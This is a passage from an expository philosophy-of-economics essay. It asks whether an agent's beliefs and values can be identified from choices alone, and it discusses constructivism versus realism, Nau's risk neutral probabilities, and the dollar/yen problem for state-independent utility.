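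Constructivists can avoid this result by including more preferences. Elliott notes that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose or a mental attitude like desire. If Ben would rather have a ticket on a wet day than on a dry one, a summary of all his preferences must distinguish him from Ana, even though nobody can offer him that choice. So constructivism implies that choices reveal everything only if preferences are limited to those that choices can express.

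A constructivist who accepts this limit needs a convention to say whether an agent's values have survived an ontology change. The grocer's beliefs about the summer have changed if we treat first crates and then ripe fruit as constant in value, but they may not have if we treat jam as constant throughout, and neither convention is mistaken. Without a convention, the constructivist can say that the grocer still ranks the old prizes the same way within each state, but not that a warm summer matters as much as it did before.

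Realists think there is a fact about whether the grocer's beliefs changed, even if choices don't reveal it, so they have a reason to look for other evidence.

### Evidence other than choices

The most obvious alternative is to ask people what they believe. This assumes that they know, that they answer honestly, and that they use numbers as the observer does. If Ana used Zynda's scale, she could truthfully answer "5.5". Paying people for accurate answers can distort what they report, as in the case of the paralysed man's wife.

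The statistician Morris DeGroot, in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), derived probabilities from judgements that one event is at least as likely as another. Ben, for example, could compare rain with a spinner stopping in a marked part of its dial. If he finds the two equally likely when the marked part covers a third of the dial, his probability for rain is 1/3. There are no prizes, so his values cannot distort the result. But the method assumes that his comparisons are consistent and that he considers the spinner fair.

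It also assumes that these judgements guide Ben's choices, which his bets can't confirm.

An observer could also look at the evidence that Ben has seen. If he has studied weather records in which a third of days were wet, he probably gives rain a probability of about 1/3. This assumes that he trusts the records and responds to them sensibly, which may be what the observer wants to find out. An observer who assumes this of a wishful thinker will conclude that he has realistic beliefs and unusual values. The proxy method avoids this assumption, though it needs others.

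A researcher who could examine the brain might look for one quantity that changes with evidence and another that changes with tastes. Finding both would support realism, but it would not distinguish Ana from Ben, because both of their descriptions have two such parts. The researcher would also need to know how to compare the quantities between states. If the brain responded equally to the prospect of a ticket on wet and dry days, that would suggest state-independent utility only if equal responses mean equal value.

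An agent's brain might not contain separate quantities for probability and utility. Elliott says that an agent can satisfy expected utility theory without literally multiplying probabilities by utilities and adding the results. Suppose an agent has learned only the products, such as how much a ticket in the rain contributes to the value of a bet, and chooses using only those. Its choices would then not come from a separate probability and utility. So whether a particular agent has its own probability and utility is partly an empirical question.

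### Nau's alternative to true probabilities

Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, starts from de Finetti's statement that probability does not exist, by which de Finetti meant that it exists only in people's minds. De Finetti measured probability by the rates at which people bet money, and Nau notes that these rates can also reflect how much money is worth to them in each state. According to Baccelli, Nau thinks that true probability makes sense only as a primitive, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

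Nau does without true probabilities rather than recommending that we ask people what they believe. In a later paper, he treats betting rates as the observable measure of belief. Economists call these rates *risk neutral probabilities*, because they are the probabilities of someone who bets at the same rates and values every unit of money equally. The wife's risk neutral probability that her husband will stay paralysed is 10 per cent, even though she believes the chance is 90 per cent.

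Nau points out that these rates follow Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives, provided that the person can't influence the evidence and has no stake in it once the state is fixed. When the barometer fell, Ben's betting rates changed exactly as Ana's beliefs did. A statistician can therefore predict Ben's later decisions without knowing what he really believes about rain.

However, Mrs Smith wants her husband's medical opinion, and betting rates can't replace it. Baccelli also thinks Nau is too pessimistic about choices, given what they can reveal about some agents who don't maximise expected utility.

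### Should evidence be limited to choices?

Economists who rely only on choices have to make assumptions, because choices can't show that utility is state-independent. Reports and brain scans can therefore be worth using even if they aren't especially reliable. If the wife says she would enjoy money much more with her husband in good health, she may be mistaken, but her answer is better evidence about her values than an assumption made without asking her.

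Baccelli points out that the revealed preference method requires only that psychological concepts correspond to patterns of choice, not that they reduce to them. So an economist can use the method and still be a realist about them. Baccelli suggests that philosophers might go further and argue that inferring beliefs from choices defeats its own purpose, because the results depend on assumptions about values that we can't test by observing choices.

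Machina's worry about untestable explanations is still a serious objection. If an observer can attribute any belief to Ben and adjust his values to fit, calling one of the combinations real doesn't help predict anything. A realist needs to show that different kinds of evidence support the same combination. If Ben says that rain has a probability of 1/3, judges it as likely as a pointer stopping in a given third of a dial, and has seen records in which a third of days are wet, the simplest explanation is that he believes what he says. Each kind of evidence could be misleading, but if he didn't believe it, they would all have to mislead in the same way.

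### Is the simplest representation the true one?

Observers who see only an agent's choices might prefer the pair with state-independent utility because it is simpler. For three prizes and two kinds of weather, Ana's description needs three utilities, while Ben's needs six. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data, so perhaps we should do the same.

Baccelli argues that simplicity is a weak reason to assume state-independent utility. Simplicity is most convincing as a reason when a theory needs some assumption that is only approximately true. Here, the agent's choices fit state-independent utility exactly, and they fit its rivals equally well. We seem to need the assumption only to infer the agent's beliefs from its bets.

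The dollar and yen example is a further problem for choosing the simplest description. Bets in dollars give the three exchange rates equal probabilities, while bets in yen give them unequal ones. As long as the only outcomes are sums in its own currency, each description has a utility that is the same in every state. Each therefore needs one utility for each sum of money, and neither is simpler in this respect. Elliott's test treats them as different beliefs, because no function can map the single value 1/3 to the three values .4054, .3243 and .2703. At most one of the two descriptions can therefore be right, and this kind of simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

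Preferring equal probabilities would be a poor way to break the tie, because whether bets in a currency yield equal probabilities has nothing to do with what the agent wants to buy, and so doesn't show whether that currency has a constant value for the agent. The rule would favour dollars for our agent. But another agent might give the three states equal probabilities when betting in yen, and .267, .333 and .4 when betting in dollars. For that agent, the same rule would favour yen.

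Including both currencies among the outcomes doesn't help, because then no state-independent utility fits the agent's preferences. If we instead describe the outcomes as what the agent can buy, we still need to know which purchases matter. Someone who pays rent in New York probably has a more stable use for dollars than for yen. That is a good reason to prefer the probabilities from dollar bets, but it depends on facts about the person's life, not on the simplicity of the description.
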